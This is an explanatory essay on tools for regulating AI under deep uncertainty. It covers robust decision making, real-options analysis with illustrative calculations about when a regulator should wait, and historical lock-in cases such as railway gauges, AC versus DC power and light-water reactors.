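*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance and recommends testing rules on simulated companies and users before applying them to real ones. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that free software such as the EMA Workbench already handles much of the computing.

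These are proposals without numerical results, and no published RDM study of AI regulation seems to exist. The closest work addresses related problems or uses people instead of simulations. TNO's *Modelling a Race for Autonomy* (2023), a Delft master's thesis, models competition between states for autonomous weapons. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts responded to the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. An exercise like this can reveal a problem that no modeller thought to include, but ten exercises can't cover many combinations of circumstances.

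A serious version of the small AI model would need wider ranges, since the open-weight lag may be anywhere from two months to two years and an attack may cost as little as a dollar. It would also need more inputs, such as the number of skilled attackers and the time hospitals take to install a patch. Ten inputs with three values each would produce 59,049 futures, so analysts usually spread a few hundred or a few thousand samples evenly across the ranges instead of running every combination.

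### Where the results can mislead

RDM avoids forecasts, but the analyst still has to choose which futures to run. In the AI model, the provider regime allows too much damage in 34 of 81 futures and the resilience regime in 27. If the analyst had left out a 12-month lag as implausible, each regime would have failed in 27 of the remaining 54 futures, so the resilience regime's entire advantage on damage depends on including that lag.

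Treating the counts as odds would bring back the earlier problem of assuming that every future is equally likely. The conditions found by scenario discovery are safer to report than the counts, because a finding such as "the policy fails when attacks are cheap and damaging" stays true however many such futures the analyst includes.

Analysts also tend to vary each input independently, even though some move together. *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* examines this problem by comparing four ways of generating futures for hundreds of water users in the Colorado basin. It warns that the choice of method could change which factors seem most important and which policies seem most robust. In the AI case, cheaper computing would probably both shorten the open-weight lag and lower the price of an attack, so some of the 81 futures are much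 less plausible than others.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody has a validated model of how AI spreads. The Colorado analysts, by contrast, modeled a river whose dams, rules and past flows were well known. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that even the science of AI risk lacks a stable consensus. The damage formula is a guess about how attackers and defenders behave, and running it thousands of times won't correct it if it is wrong.

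Defenders of RDM can reply that they use models to explore assumptions, not to predict, so they can test rival formulas too. Suppose attackers make 200 attempts a year regardless of the cost of computing. That leaves 27 distinct futures. The provider regime allows too much damage in 11 of them, the resilience regime in 9, and the double-budget hybrid in 6. The ranking is the same as before, which is somewhat reassuring. But a regulator can only test formulas that somebody has thought of. No setting of these four inputs would produce a future in which companies keep their strongest models for internal use.

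The analysis also uses the same 81 futures for every regime, although a costly provider regime may drive users towards hosts that ignore the rules. If the regime lowered the share of hosting that obeys the rules by 25 percentage points in every future, the number of futures with too much damage would rise from 34 to 42. Modellers can account for this by treating compliance abroad as a result of the policy, which moves it from X to R. They then need to know how strongly users react, which nobody has measured either.

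### Does it help opponents to agree?

RDM's developers value the conversations it produces as much as the calculations. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that relying on predictions can undermine trust in experts when the future is likely to surprise everyone. He thinks methods like RDM can "repair the fractured conversations" between experts, decision-makers and the public, because people work out the options together and use several models instead of one official forecast.

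The mechanism is plausible. Someone who expects open-weight models to dominate can ask for futures with a very short lag, and someone who expects central services to win can ask for long ones, so neither has to concede anything before the analysis begins. Afterwards they can discuss what would change their minds, as with the compliance cost in the AI model.

A dispute over terrorism insurance shows how useful this can be. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers, which the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated would cost taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues ran thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain inputs and found that two mattered most: the chance of an attack causing over $40 billion in losses, and how much of the uninsured losses a future Congress would pay for. Both agencies had assumed that Congress would pay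 for none of them, but at almost any other level of compensation the guarantee saved taxpayers money.

Congress renewed the guarantee, and RAND says the analysis contributed significantly to the debate. But legislators had other reasons to renew it, including pressure from the property industry, so the vote doesn't show that the analysis changed anyone's mind. RAND also reports that the California agency won support for its water plan even from people who doubted climate change. That is closer to what Lempert claims, but the report comes from the team that did the work, and there was no comparison agency that hadn't used RDM.

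There is better evidence for deliberation in general. *How Deliberation Happens*, by Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, analysed 19 forums in which people discussed political questions and found that the quality of their reasoning improved in the vast majority. This suggests that good conditions for discussion help, but it doesn't show that adding thousands of simulations helps further. RDM's developers list a fuller evaluation of its effects as future work.

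A trial would be fairly cheap. Researchers could recruit people from both sides of the open-weights dispute, give half the groups a conventional forecast and the other half a set of stress tests, and compare which policies each group could accept before and after. Agreement alone would be a poor measure, since a confident presentation of a bad model might also produce it, so researchers would also need to check whether participants could explain when their chosen policy would fail.

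## When waiting is worth its cost: real-options analysis

The California water agency made its plan more robust by postponing some decisions. Real-options analysis puts a value on postponing decisions in this way. A real option is the ability, but not the obligation, to make or change an investment after learning more.

A regulator that waits before choosing between the provider and resilience regimes will know more about the open-weight lag, the cost of computing and the developers' plans, but it also risks losses because attackers won't hold off until it decides.

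### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in an article the same year, worked out part of this theory by studying irreversible decisions, such as developing a forest. A government that preserves the forest this year can still develop it next year, but it can't undo development. If the government will know more next year about what the forest is worth, preserving it now has an extra value that a comparison of average benefits leaves out.

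Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses this value as a difference between two averages. Let B(d) be the later benefit of choice d, where d is either "preserve" or "develop", and let E stand for the average over all possible outcomes. Then

option value = E[max B(d)] − max E[B(d)].

The first term is the average benefit if the government learns the truth and then chooses. The second is the benefit if it has to choose using averages alone. The difference is never negative, since the government can always ignore what it learns, and is zero if nothing it could learn would change its choice. This holds even if the government is not risk-averse.

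The option value of waiting, which environmental economists call quasi-option value, depends on learning. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes that delay gains nothing if further information can't resolve the ignorance. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whatever the government decided. That assumption is only partly true of AI. A regulator will find out the price of chips without doing anything, but it won't find out how well hosting companies can detect misuse until it gets some of them to try.

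Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the same idea for business investment in a 1994 book. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives a simple example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building the factory today gives an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises gives $386, so the firm should wait, even though building today is profitable. If the factory cost less than $642, the lost year of sales would outweigh the risk of a low price, and the firm should build at once.

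### A regulator that can wait

Suppose a government thinks that the central-service and local-model futures are equally likely (all numbers here are illustrative). If it builds a provider regime today, it pays 60 and gets back 150 in the central-service future or 20 in the local-model future. It could instead follow a proposal called "radical optionality" and spend 10 on capacity that either regime would need, such as technical staff and testing equipment. Once it knows which future has arrived, it spends 60 on the matching regime. Starting late reduces the return to 120, but the government gets it in either future.

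build now: ½ × 150 + ½ × 20 − 60 = 25

wait: 120 − 60 − 10 = 50

Waiting is better by 25. This advantage disappears if the delay causes more than 25 of additional harm, such as from an attack on hospitals that a regime built today would have prevented.

All of the gain from waiting comes from learning. A government that waited and then picked a regime blindly would spend 70 to get 70 on average. Learning is therefore worth 50 to a government that has already waited, but by waiting it gave up the 25 it would have netted by acting today. Waiting therefore gains it only 25, which is the figure to compare with the harm from delay. Fisher treated the environmental economists' option value and Dixit and Pindyck's as equivalent. The OECD explains that the value of learning overstates the gain from waiting when, as here, the best plan without learning is to commit now.

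The government may also misread which future it is in. If its signal is right with probability r, and a mismatched regime returns 20, waiting yields

120r + 20(1 − r) − 70 = 100r − 50.

This exceeds 25 only if r is above 0.75, so the signal must be right more than 75 percent of the time. If the delay also causes 10 of harm, that threshold rises to 85 percent. Few signals about AI's future are that reliable years in advance, and choosing them is a separate problem.

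Waiting can be the better choice even when the two futures are not equally likely. If the central-service future has probability p, building the provider regime today yields 130p − 40, while waiting for a perfect signal yields 50 whatever p is. Waiting is therefore better than building the provider regime when p is below about 0.69. If the figures for a resilience regime are the mirror image, building that regime today is better than waiting only when p is below about 0.31. So two people who put the chance of a central-service future at 40 percent and 65 percent can agree to wait.

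But the example overstates the value of waiting, because it doesn't let the government correct an early mistake. Suppose the government builds the provider regime today and, if the local-model future arrives, spends another 60 on a resilience regime that raises the return from 20 to 120. It then nets 0 in that future and 90 in the other, an average of 45, compared with 50 for waiting. Reusing parts of the early regime also reduces the advantage of waiting. If the provider regime's staff and legal powers were useful enough to return 70 in the local-model future, building today would yield an average of 50, the same as waiting. Waiting is most valuable when an early commitment is hard to undo or adapt.

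A regulator that uses minimum standards also has to apply them to the waiting period. Waiting yields 50 in both futures, while building the provider regime today yields either 90 or −40. Waiting therefore has the better worst case. But 50 is a total over many years, and it could include a year in which hospitals had no protection.

### How far benefits should exceed costs

Uncertainty rarely disappears after one year. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel, in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), studied a project whose value keeps changing unpredictably. Let V be the value of the finished project and I its cost, which the investor can't recover. The usual rule is to invest when V is greater than I. In McDonald and Siegel's model, the investor should wait until V reaches a higher value, V*, given by

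V*/I = b/(b − 1).

Pindyck derives b from three inputs:

b = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}.

Here r is the interest rate on a safe investment. The volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage changes in the project's value. The payout rate, δ, is the project's yearly income as a share of its value. An investor who is waiting doesn't receive this income, so δ measures the cost of delay. The value of the option to invest is proportional to V raised to the power b.

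When the interest and payout rates are both 4 percent, the formula becomes

b = ½ + √(¼ + 0.08/σ²).

At a volatility of 20 percent, b is 2 and the threshold V*/I is also 2, so the investor should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. At 40 percent, b falls to about 1.37 and the threshold rises to about 3.7. The threshold rises because higher volatility makes large gains and large losses both more likely, and an investor who waits can still take the gains but avoid the losses.

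| Volatility | V*/I with a 4% payout rate | V*/I with an 8% payout rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 2.3 |

For a new AI agency, the payout is the harm it would prevent each year. Suppose the agency costs $100 million and its value has a volatility of 40 percent. If it would prevent harm worth 4 percent of its value each year, the government should wait until the agency is worth about $370 million. At 8 percent, it should wait only until the agency is worth about $230 million, so the case for waiting is weaker when a threat is already doing more damage.

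A regulator can use the formula to see whether each input raises or lowers the threshold, but it shouldn't rely on the exact figure. Nobody trades AI agencies, so no market price shows how volatile their value is. Pindyck notes that without traded assets whose prices move with the project's value, there is no theory for choosing the right discount rate. The formula also assumes that the value changes gradually and that the chance to invest lasts forever, but a regulator's chance to control a model may end on the day its developer publishes the weights. When there is less time to delay, the decision is closer to the usual comparison of benefits and costs.

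### Which action should wait?

A government that puts off regulation may allow something it can't reverse. So although "keep your options open" sounds like advice to put off regulation, a government can't tell from that advice alone which action to delay.

Climate policy has the same difficulty. A government that cuts emissions too early can't recover the money, and one that acts too late can't reverse the warming. Pommeret and Prieur, in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, observe that the two effects "pull in opposite directions", since unrecoverable costs favour a weaker or later policy and permanent damage favours a stronger or earlier one. According to Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, unrecoverable costs and political inflexibility often have the larger effect. Sims re-examines this result for cases with a tipping point, beyond which the damage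 is permanent. A release of model weights is more like a tipping point than a slow build-up of pollution, so the usual result may not carry over to AI.

Most of the decisions about AI can be hard to reverse whichever way they go.

| Decision | If the government acts now, it may be stuck with | If it waits, it may be stuck with |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the release of weights | Developers and users who have left for other countries or closed services | Published weights that nobody can recall |
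| Set up a licensing agency | Staff, laws and habits suited to a market that has changed | Large providers that have grown up without supervision |
| Build a public data centre | An unused building and ageing chips | Dependence on foreign services |

Repealing a restriction on open weights doesn't necessarily bring users back, as the earlier tipping example showed. By then, volunteers who maintained the tools for local models may have moved on, and companies may have rebuilt their software around a closed service. This loss of openness is easy to overlook because a government can repeal a restriction but can't recall released weights.

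Suppose a government can hold back an open-weight model for a year while tests establish whether it is dangerous. To use illustrative numbers again, there is a 5 percent chance that it is, releasing a dangerous model would do 1,000 units of harm, and holding back a safe one for a year would forfeit 20 units of benefit. Waiting avoids 50 units of expected harm and forfeits 19 units of expected benefit, so the government should wait.

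Now suppose there is a probability k that the government never lifts the restriction, even if the model turns out to be safe, and that this costs another 200. The government should hold the model back only if

0.05 × 1,000 > 0.95 × (20 + 200k).

Temporarily restricting the release is better than allowing it when k, the probability that the restriction becomes permanent, is below about 0.16. If k is higher, the government should allow the release, even though it can't recall the weights and the chance of danger hasn't changed. A law under which the restriction expires unless the legislature renews it would reduce k and make a temporary restriction easier to justify.

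The right timing can also differ between measures. To preserve its ability to change course, a government might hold back one dangerous model, postpone its public data centre and hire technical staff immediately. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

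### Adopting a risky technology gradually

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply these ideas to AI. They ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that speeds up growth but may turn out to be very harmful. In their model, each sector of the economy uses either the old technology or the new one. A disaster may reveal that the new technology is harmful, and some sectors will then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one.

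Acemoglu and Lensman's condition for a sector to adopt the new technology is, in simplified form,

extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss if the sector can't switch back.

Here μ is the current probability that the technology will cause a disaster at some point, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and η is the probability that the sector can't switch back. In the numerical example, these start at 20 percent, 5 percent and 50 percent. Their product is 0.005, so a sector should adopt the technology only if the loss is less than 200 times the extra output it gains in a year.

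People learn slowly in this example. Five years without a disaster reduce its estimated probability from 20 percent to about 16 percent, and twenty years reduce it to about 8 percent. So the best adoption path starts slowly and speeds up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent, compared with 2 percent growth for the old technology.

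In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly if the damage it could do is large. One reason is that they assume a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Another is that faster growth puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay gives up relatively little. They set damages at one to five times a sector's output. When damages are small, faster growth is a reason for faster adoption.

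In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. A government could correct this with a different tax for each sector, but it would need detailed information to set the rates. A simpler policy bans the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaves the others free to use it. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, when firms bear only part of the harm, some policy of this kind is always better than no regulation.

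Their policy best suits a central-service future, because a provider can serve schools while refusing power stations. When a developer publishes a model's weights, every sector gets access at once, and no one can make the weights private again. Raising η from 50 to 100 percent doubles the expected loss in the adoption condition. A government could still forbid power stations to use the model, but this wouldn't stop an attacker from using it against them.

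Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed however widely they use the technology. If people discover AI's problems mainly by using it, very slow adoption would also slow the learning that justifies adopting slowly. Their planner also chooses between an old and a new technology, not between two ways of regulating the new one, so the 40 or 60 years can't be used to estimate how long a regulator should wait before choosing a regime.

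### A limit that moves as the regulator learns

That model assumes everyone learns the same things at the same time, but developers know more about their own systems than regulators do and may have reasons to withhold what they know. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a regulator that doesn't know what the developer will discover, or how soon. They use a form of maximin, looking for the policy with the best guaranteed result across every way the developer might learn. One such policy combines a fixed charge for taking part with a hard quota on how far development can go.

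Once the developer has paid the charge, it pays nothing extra for further work, so the charge doesn't affect when it decides to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume the developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would. If bad news makes the developer want to stop, the regulator would therefore want to stop too.

The quota is for a developer that is only mildly optimistic and may carry on when the regulator, knowing the same facts, would stop. This is most dangerous when the harm is rare and extreme, because a long period without bad news can keep the developer just confident enough to continue. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator's losses can then be unlimited without regulation. A tax that rises steadily with the amount of development doesn't remove the problem, because the developer may become just optimistic enough to carry on despite the tax.

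If the regulator is also learning, it should relax the quota as it becomes more confident that the technology is safe and tighten it as it becomes more worried. It should base these changes only on its own beliefs, not on the developer's assurances. The regulator therefore needs its own experts, or it will have no good reason to change the quota.

Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest the amount of computing used in training as one measure of development. A regulator could put their idea into practice for a few large companies by capping that amount and adjusting the cap as evidence came in. But their model has a single developer, whose progress the regulator can observe and stop. An American cap wouldn't bind a Chinese developer, and a cap on training wouldn't stop users from modifying a published model.

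The regulator sets the charge equal to everything the developer would expect to gain by developing up to the quota if it learned nothing new. This is a particular problem for open-weight developers, which may create a lot of value for others but earn too little to pay. The quota could still be useful without the charge, for example as a cap on the capability of models whose weights are published. But Koh and Sanguanmoo's guarantee would not necessarily apply to that version, and the cap would work only while few developers could reach it.

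### Pilot early, commit late

A company that wants to use AI faces a choice like the regulator's. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, September 2026) compares deploying a full system now, waiting to see how the technology develops, and running a pilot that teaches the company's staff how to use AI but earns nothing. The pilot is better than waiting exactly when it adds more to the expected value of the later decision than it costs.

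The same test applies to the regulator's spending on shared capacity. Suppose that without this capacity, a regime built later would return 100 instead of 120. Waiting without it would then net 40, compared with 50 for spending 10 on capacity first and then waiting. If the capacity raised the later return by less than 10, the spending would not be worth its cost. A pilot that produces an impressive report but no skills either regime could use would fail this test.

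Tewari finds that faster progress in AI can be a reason to delay full deployment, because a system installed today may not benefit from later improvements. In one illustrative case, a system that captures 20 percent of later progress has a value of −0.098, compared with 0.117 for a pilot and 0.014 for waiting. If the system captures 80 percent, its value rises to 0.358 and a company should deploy it now. Similarly, a statute that lets the agency revise its compute threshold is safer to pass early than one that fixes the threshold, which will fit less well as training becomes more efficient.

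The comparison is limited because a company that waits mostly loses its own earnings, while a regulator that waits may harm other people. Tewari also measures AI progress on a single scale, while the regulator needs to know which of two different futures is coming. The model treats the lessons of a pilot as certain, although regulators sometimes learn very little from real pilots. The numbers are invented to illustrate the theory, and Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI.

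Tewari's most practical advice is to decide in advance what would turn a pilot into a full deployment and what would end it, because a pilot without such a rule can become a permanent expense.

### A plan with several stages may not be an option

Adner and Levinthal (2004) make a stronger version of this point in *What Is Not a Real Option*, arguing that having stages does not make a sequence of investments a real option. The holder of a financial option can buy an asset at an agreed price or let the option lapse. An organisation that explores new possibilities keeps discovering other things it could do, which makes it harder to say when the original project has failed and should stop.

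Suppose a government opens a trial office to license AI developers, and then most users switch to local models. The office might offer to license hosting companies instead, advise hospitals, or represent the country in international talks. Each suggestion could be reasonable, and the government might never have to consider closing the office.

This failure can remove all the value of waiting. In the earlier example, the government spends 10 on shared capacity and then receives a perfect signal. Suppose that if the local-model future arrives, the government builds the matching resilience regime only with probability s, and otherwise builds a provider regime anyway, perhaps because that is what its new staff know how to run. Waiting is then worth 50s on average. If s is one half, that is 25, the same as building the provider regime at the start, and if s is zero, waiting is worth nothing.

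In *Real options and real tradeoffs*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) argued that strict rules for stopping make it easier to end a failed project but can also throw away useful discoveries. They were replying to critics who thought better management could solve the difficulty of stopping. For example, if the law closed the licensing office as soon as local models accounted for half of all use, the office would close even if it had just found a good way to monitor hosting companies.

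The rule for stopping a project should depend on what the government is buying. A public data centre has a known purpose and a high cost, so the government can set firm conditions for cancelling each stage before construction starts. A small research team is cheap, and its unexpected findings may be the most useful thing it produces, so it can have more freedom to change direction. In both cases, the decision to continue should belong to someone whose job doesn't depend on the project continuing. For example, funding could end on a fixed date unless the legislature votes to renew it.

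## How earlier infrastructure choices became hard to reverse

A law can close a licensing office on a fixed date, but closing a railway or power network is much harder because many other people have bought equipment that depends on it. This is lock-in, where leaving an earlier choice costs much more than choosing differently at the start would have. Railways, electricity and nuclear power have all had some lock-in, and their histories help show which AI investments a government could later undo.

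### What keeps an old choice in place

The simplest cause is sunk cost, money already spent that nobody can get back. Suppose an old type of plant costs 40 a year to run, a new type costs 25, and building either adds 20 a year (illustrative numbers). Someone starting from scratch would build the new type, for 45 a year instead of 60. But an owner who has already paid for the old plant would keep it, because running it costs 40 a year and switching to the new type would cost 45. In *Path Dependence*, a survey of the subject, the economic historian Puffert considers this the least interesting form of the problem because it ends when the old equipment wears out.

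Learning by doing gives an established design a lasting advantage. Engineers who have built twenty plants of one design know its faults and how to build the next one more cheaply. A rival design starts without that experience, even if it has more potential.

Network effects make a technology more valuable to each user as others adopt it. In the earlier example, they tip AI users towards either central services or local models.

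Lock-in can also happen when people invest to match what others already have. When a railway's track wears out, the railway has to lay new track of the same width to fit its existing wagons. When the wagons wear out, their replacements have to fit the track, so the width can outlast every piece of equipment that uses it.

Finally, a system creates political interests, because some people come to depend on the rules that support it. Britain's small coal wagons were hard to replace both for this reason and because other investments had been made to match them. In 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked them as "silly little bobtailed carriages". Puffert cites later research by Scott, who found that large modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 percent and given society a return of about 24 percent on the investment.

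But mines and other firms owned many of the wagons, and a railway would have saved little until most of the old ones were gone. The law also required railways to carry the old wagons at set rates or pay their owners heavy compensation. Those rules had made sense in the mid-nineteenth century, when they protected wagon owners from unfair treatment by the railways. The small wagons stayed in use until the government nationalised both the railways and the mines after the Second World War.

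### Arthur's model of adoption

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) modeled people who arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. Some prefer A and others prefer B. In a simple version, each person gets 10 from the technology they prefer or 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for each earlier person who chose the same technology.

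At first everyone follows their own taste. But someone who prefers B will choose A once

8 + 0.1a > 10 + 0.1b, so a − b > 20.

Once A is 21 adopters ahead, everyone who arrives chooses A, and its lead only grows. If the two kinds of people are equally common and arrive in random order, either technology may win, and nobody could predict which from people's tastes. On average, it takes 441 arrivals before one technology is 21 ahead.

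Changing the result also becomes more expensive as A's lead grows. When A leads by 100, a government would have to pay more than 8 to get the next person who prefers B to choose it. When A leads by 200, the government would have to pay more than 18. Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies could not easily undo this kind of lock-in.

In that version, neither outcome is worse for people as a whole. In Arthur's second version, the technology that is worse in the long run can win. Everyone has the same tastes, and B starts out worse but improves faster with use.

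| Previous adopters of the same technology | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first person chooses A, because A gives them 10 and B would give them only 4. Everyone else also chooses A, because B never gets the users it needs to improve. A hundred people who all choose A get a total of 1,495, but they would have got 1,885 if they had all chosen B.

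Before anyone had chosen, a government could have steered everyone to B by making up the difference for the first 20 people, at a total cost of 63. Once 50 people have chosen A, it would have to subsidise the next 37, at a cost of about 207. Acting early would save the government most of that money, but it would have to know by then that B would be better.

### Railway gauges

The gauge of a railway is the distance between its rails. In the 1820s nobody knew which gauge would suit steam locomotives best, and few people expected local lines to join up into national networks. George Stephenson built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, with the 4-foot-8-inch gauge of the coal tramways where he had learned his trade, plus half an inch for clearance. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (Puffert, 2001) reports that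 most railway engineers now think the best gauge is somewhat broader than Stephenson's, but don't think the loss from using his is great.

Having many railway gauges did more harm than having a slightly narrow one. Puffert's *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890* describes how, by the 1860s, the eastern half of North America had nine regions with their own standard gauges. From an average starting point, a train could reach less than a fifth of the continent's network without meeting a change of gauge. Most of Ohio used 4 feet 10 inches because an early railway there had bought a surplus locomotive from New Jersey, reportedly for its unusual whistle, and built its track to fit. The promoters of the Erie Railroad in New York welcomed a different gauge because they thought it would keep traffic from going to rival lines, but as long-distance trade grew, it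 mostly kept traffic from coming in.

Puffert also simulated 256 railway lines that each chose a gauge when built and could convert later. In one run, the continent remained permanently divided, with most lines on the broad gauge. When he changed the lines' preferences very slightly, a single line chose the narrow gauge instead. The narrow-gauge networks then joined up, and every line eventually converted to narrow.

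The turning point for track gauge in North America came in the late 1860s, when Midwestern grain was moving from ships to trains and breaks of gauge, where tracks of different widths met, were becoming expensive. In 1865 and 1866 a Canadian railway laid a third rail so that trains of two gauges could use its route, and two American railways paid a substantial share of the cost. The Pennsylvania Railroad leased three lines across Ohio in 1869 and narrowed their tracks. The South was the last large region to change. Its railway managers agreed to convert together, and on 31 May and 1 June 1886 their workers altered more than 13,000 miles of track.

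The southern conversions were surprisingly cheap. *The Standardization of Track Gauge* puts their cost at about $150 a mile, including equipment, or roughly $2 million for those 13,000 miles. Workers often only had to pull up the spikes, move one rail and spike it down again. Converting a more heavily built line in 1871 had cost $1,066 a mile, plus $5,060 for each locomotive.

Australia waited much longer to standardize its railway gauge. In the early 1850s New South Wales persuaded Victoria and South Australia to adopt a gauge of 5 feet 3 inches, then appointed a new engineer and switched to Stephenson's gauge. Victoria had already ordered its equipment, and the British colonial administration refused to intervene. Fixing the mismatch in 1853 would have cost an estimated £15,000 to £20,000. The estimate had risen to £2.4 million by 1897 and £12.1 million by 1913, at least 600 times the original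 figure.

The Australians knew they had a problem, but their separate government-owned railways couldn't agree how to split the cost. In North America, a railway that stood to gain could pay another to convert or lease its lines. Conversion therefore depended on who owned the railways as well as the engineering.

Gateways, which let incompatible systems work together, had mixed results. Railways used hoists to swap the wheels under wagons, and one tried adjustable wheels, but they worked badly. Third rails were more successful. After the Erie Railroad finished adding one to its main route in 1878, more than 20 companies with branch lines could convert when it suited them. Some broad-gauge service continued until the early 1880s, so the railways could use up locomotives they couldn't convert.

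A railway can also prepare for a gateway before it needs one. Converting Spain's broad-gauge network was too expensive, at an estimated $5 billion. So during routine maintenance, Spain began to install concrete sleepers that could take either gauge, which in effect gave it a real option to convert later.

### Direct and alternating current

Thomas Edison's first central power station opened on Pearl Street in New York in 1882. It supplied direct current (DC), which flows one way, at 110 volts, and could do so economically only within about a mile. Engineers can easily raise the voltage of alternating current (AC), which reverses direction at regular intervals, to send it long distances, then lower it again for the customer. George Westinghouse's company installed its first AC system in Buffalo in 1886.

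AC's advantage over long distances didn't settle the choice between AC and DC, because nobody knew what people would use electricity for. Millard (1992) explains in *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems and the Persistence of Direct Current* that most of the industry's profits in the 1890s came from trams in crowded cities, where distance mattered less. Trams and lifts needed motors that could pull strongly from a standstill, which DC motors did better.

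Politics also held AC back. Edison's laboratory killed dogs, calves and horses with alternating current to show it was dangerous. Fear of electric shock led to regulations that slowed the spread of AC in North America and stopped it in Britain. In 1888 Sebastian Ferranti built a huge AC station at Deptford, outside London, meant to light a million bulbs. It never got the market it needed because London's local authorities preferred to keep their own small, expensive systems.

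Edison's company soon lost its reason to resist AC. In 1892 it merged with a rival to form General Electric, and Edison left the lighting business, according to the Edison Papers. General Electric quickly began making AC equipment. In 1895 the planners of the Niagara Falls power station chose AC too, but the station's largest customers converted the current to DC for trams and city power.

They could do this because of the rotary converter, an AC motor and a DC generator in one machine (Greenberg, *Rotary Converter Power Technology*). It let a city buy cheap power from a distant AC station without replacing its DC wires, trams and motors. *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux* (David and Bunn, 1991) uses the converter as its main example of a gateway, and links it to both the expansion of AC and the displacement of DC from American power supply between 1890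 and 1910.

DC lasted longer among customers than in power stations. Millard found that mixed systems, in which AC stations fed older DC networks, were the dominant form of supply in the early twentieth century. ETHW's *AC vs. DC* records that Manhattan's last DC customer was not disconnected until 2007. The converter spared cities the cost of replacing everything at once, but it let them put off the rest of the change for decades. It also favored AC by giving AC stations access to DC's best customers.

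### Light-water reactors

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. Cowan (1990) argued that this design came to dominate the market even though experts considered other designs better. The US Navy had chosen it for submarines and paid for much of its development. The submarine *Nautilus*, launched in 1954, used a light-water reactor, and so did the civilian power station that opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. According to Puffert's summary of Cowan, the design was adopted quickly because, during the Cold War, the political value of showing a peaceful use for nuclear technology outweighed the value of finding the most efficient design.

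The cost of building a nuclear plant was very uncertain. General Electric and Westinghouse sold 14 plants on "turnkey" terms, delivering each finished plant for an agreed price, and lost a lot of money on them. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) found that these low prices, along with optimistic assumptions about economies of scale, led many electricity companies to underestimate what a reactor would cost. The companies then ordered more plants without a fixed price. By the time real cost figures for the earliest commercial plants came out, they had already ordered most of the plants that exist today.

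Britain and France spent 15 years trying to establish gas-graphite reactors as a rival to light water reactors. Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* quotes a history by Bupp and Derian, according to which the last gas-graphite plant was sold to Spain in 1967. By the end of 1975, light water reactors dominated the world market, and only Canada's heavy-water design remained as potential competition.

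Different reactor designs can feed the same grid, so switching designs didn't require converting old reactors. Switching was hard because another design would have needed years of engineering and trial plants to catch up. A gateway would have been little help, since it can't transfer the experience gained on one kind of reactor to a very different kind.

Cowan's argument depends on how good the neglected designs would have become with the same support, which nobody can observe. Two governments supported the gas-graphite design for 15 years and it still lost, so a lack of support can't be the whole explanation. There is stronger evidence that electricity companies committed themselves before the first results were available, and a regulator could make the same mistake with AI.

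### A law written for digital tape

Laws can also depend on a technology that doesn't last. Winter and Bullock (2026) say in *Radical Optionality* that the arrival of the personal computer made the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed.

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 dealt mainly with digital audio tape, which let people make near-perfect copies of music at home. Digital recorders had to include a system that allowed copies of an original but not copies of those copies. Manufacturers and importers paid a royalty of 2 percent on recorders and 3 percent on blank tapes and discs. In return, the Act protected consumers from lawsuits over private copying. The rules covered only machines designed or marketed mainly for copying audio, which excluded ordinary computers. In 1999, in *RIAA v. Diamond Multimedia*, a federal appeals court ruled that the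 Act didn't cover the Rio, an early portable music player, because it copied its files from a computer's hard drive.

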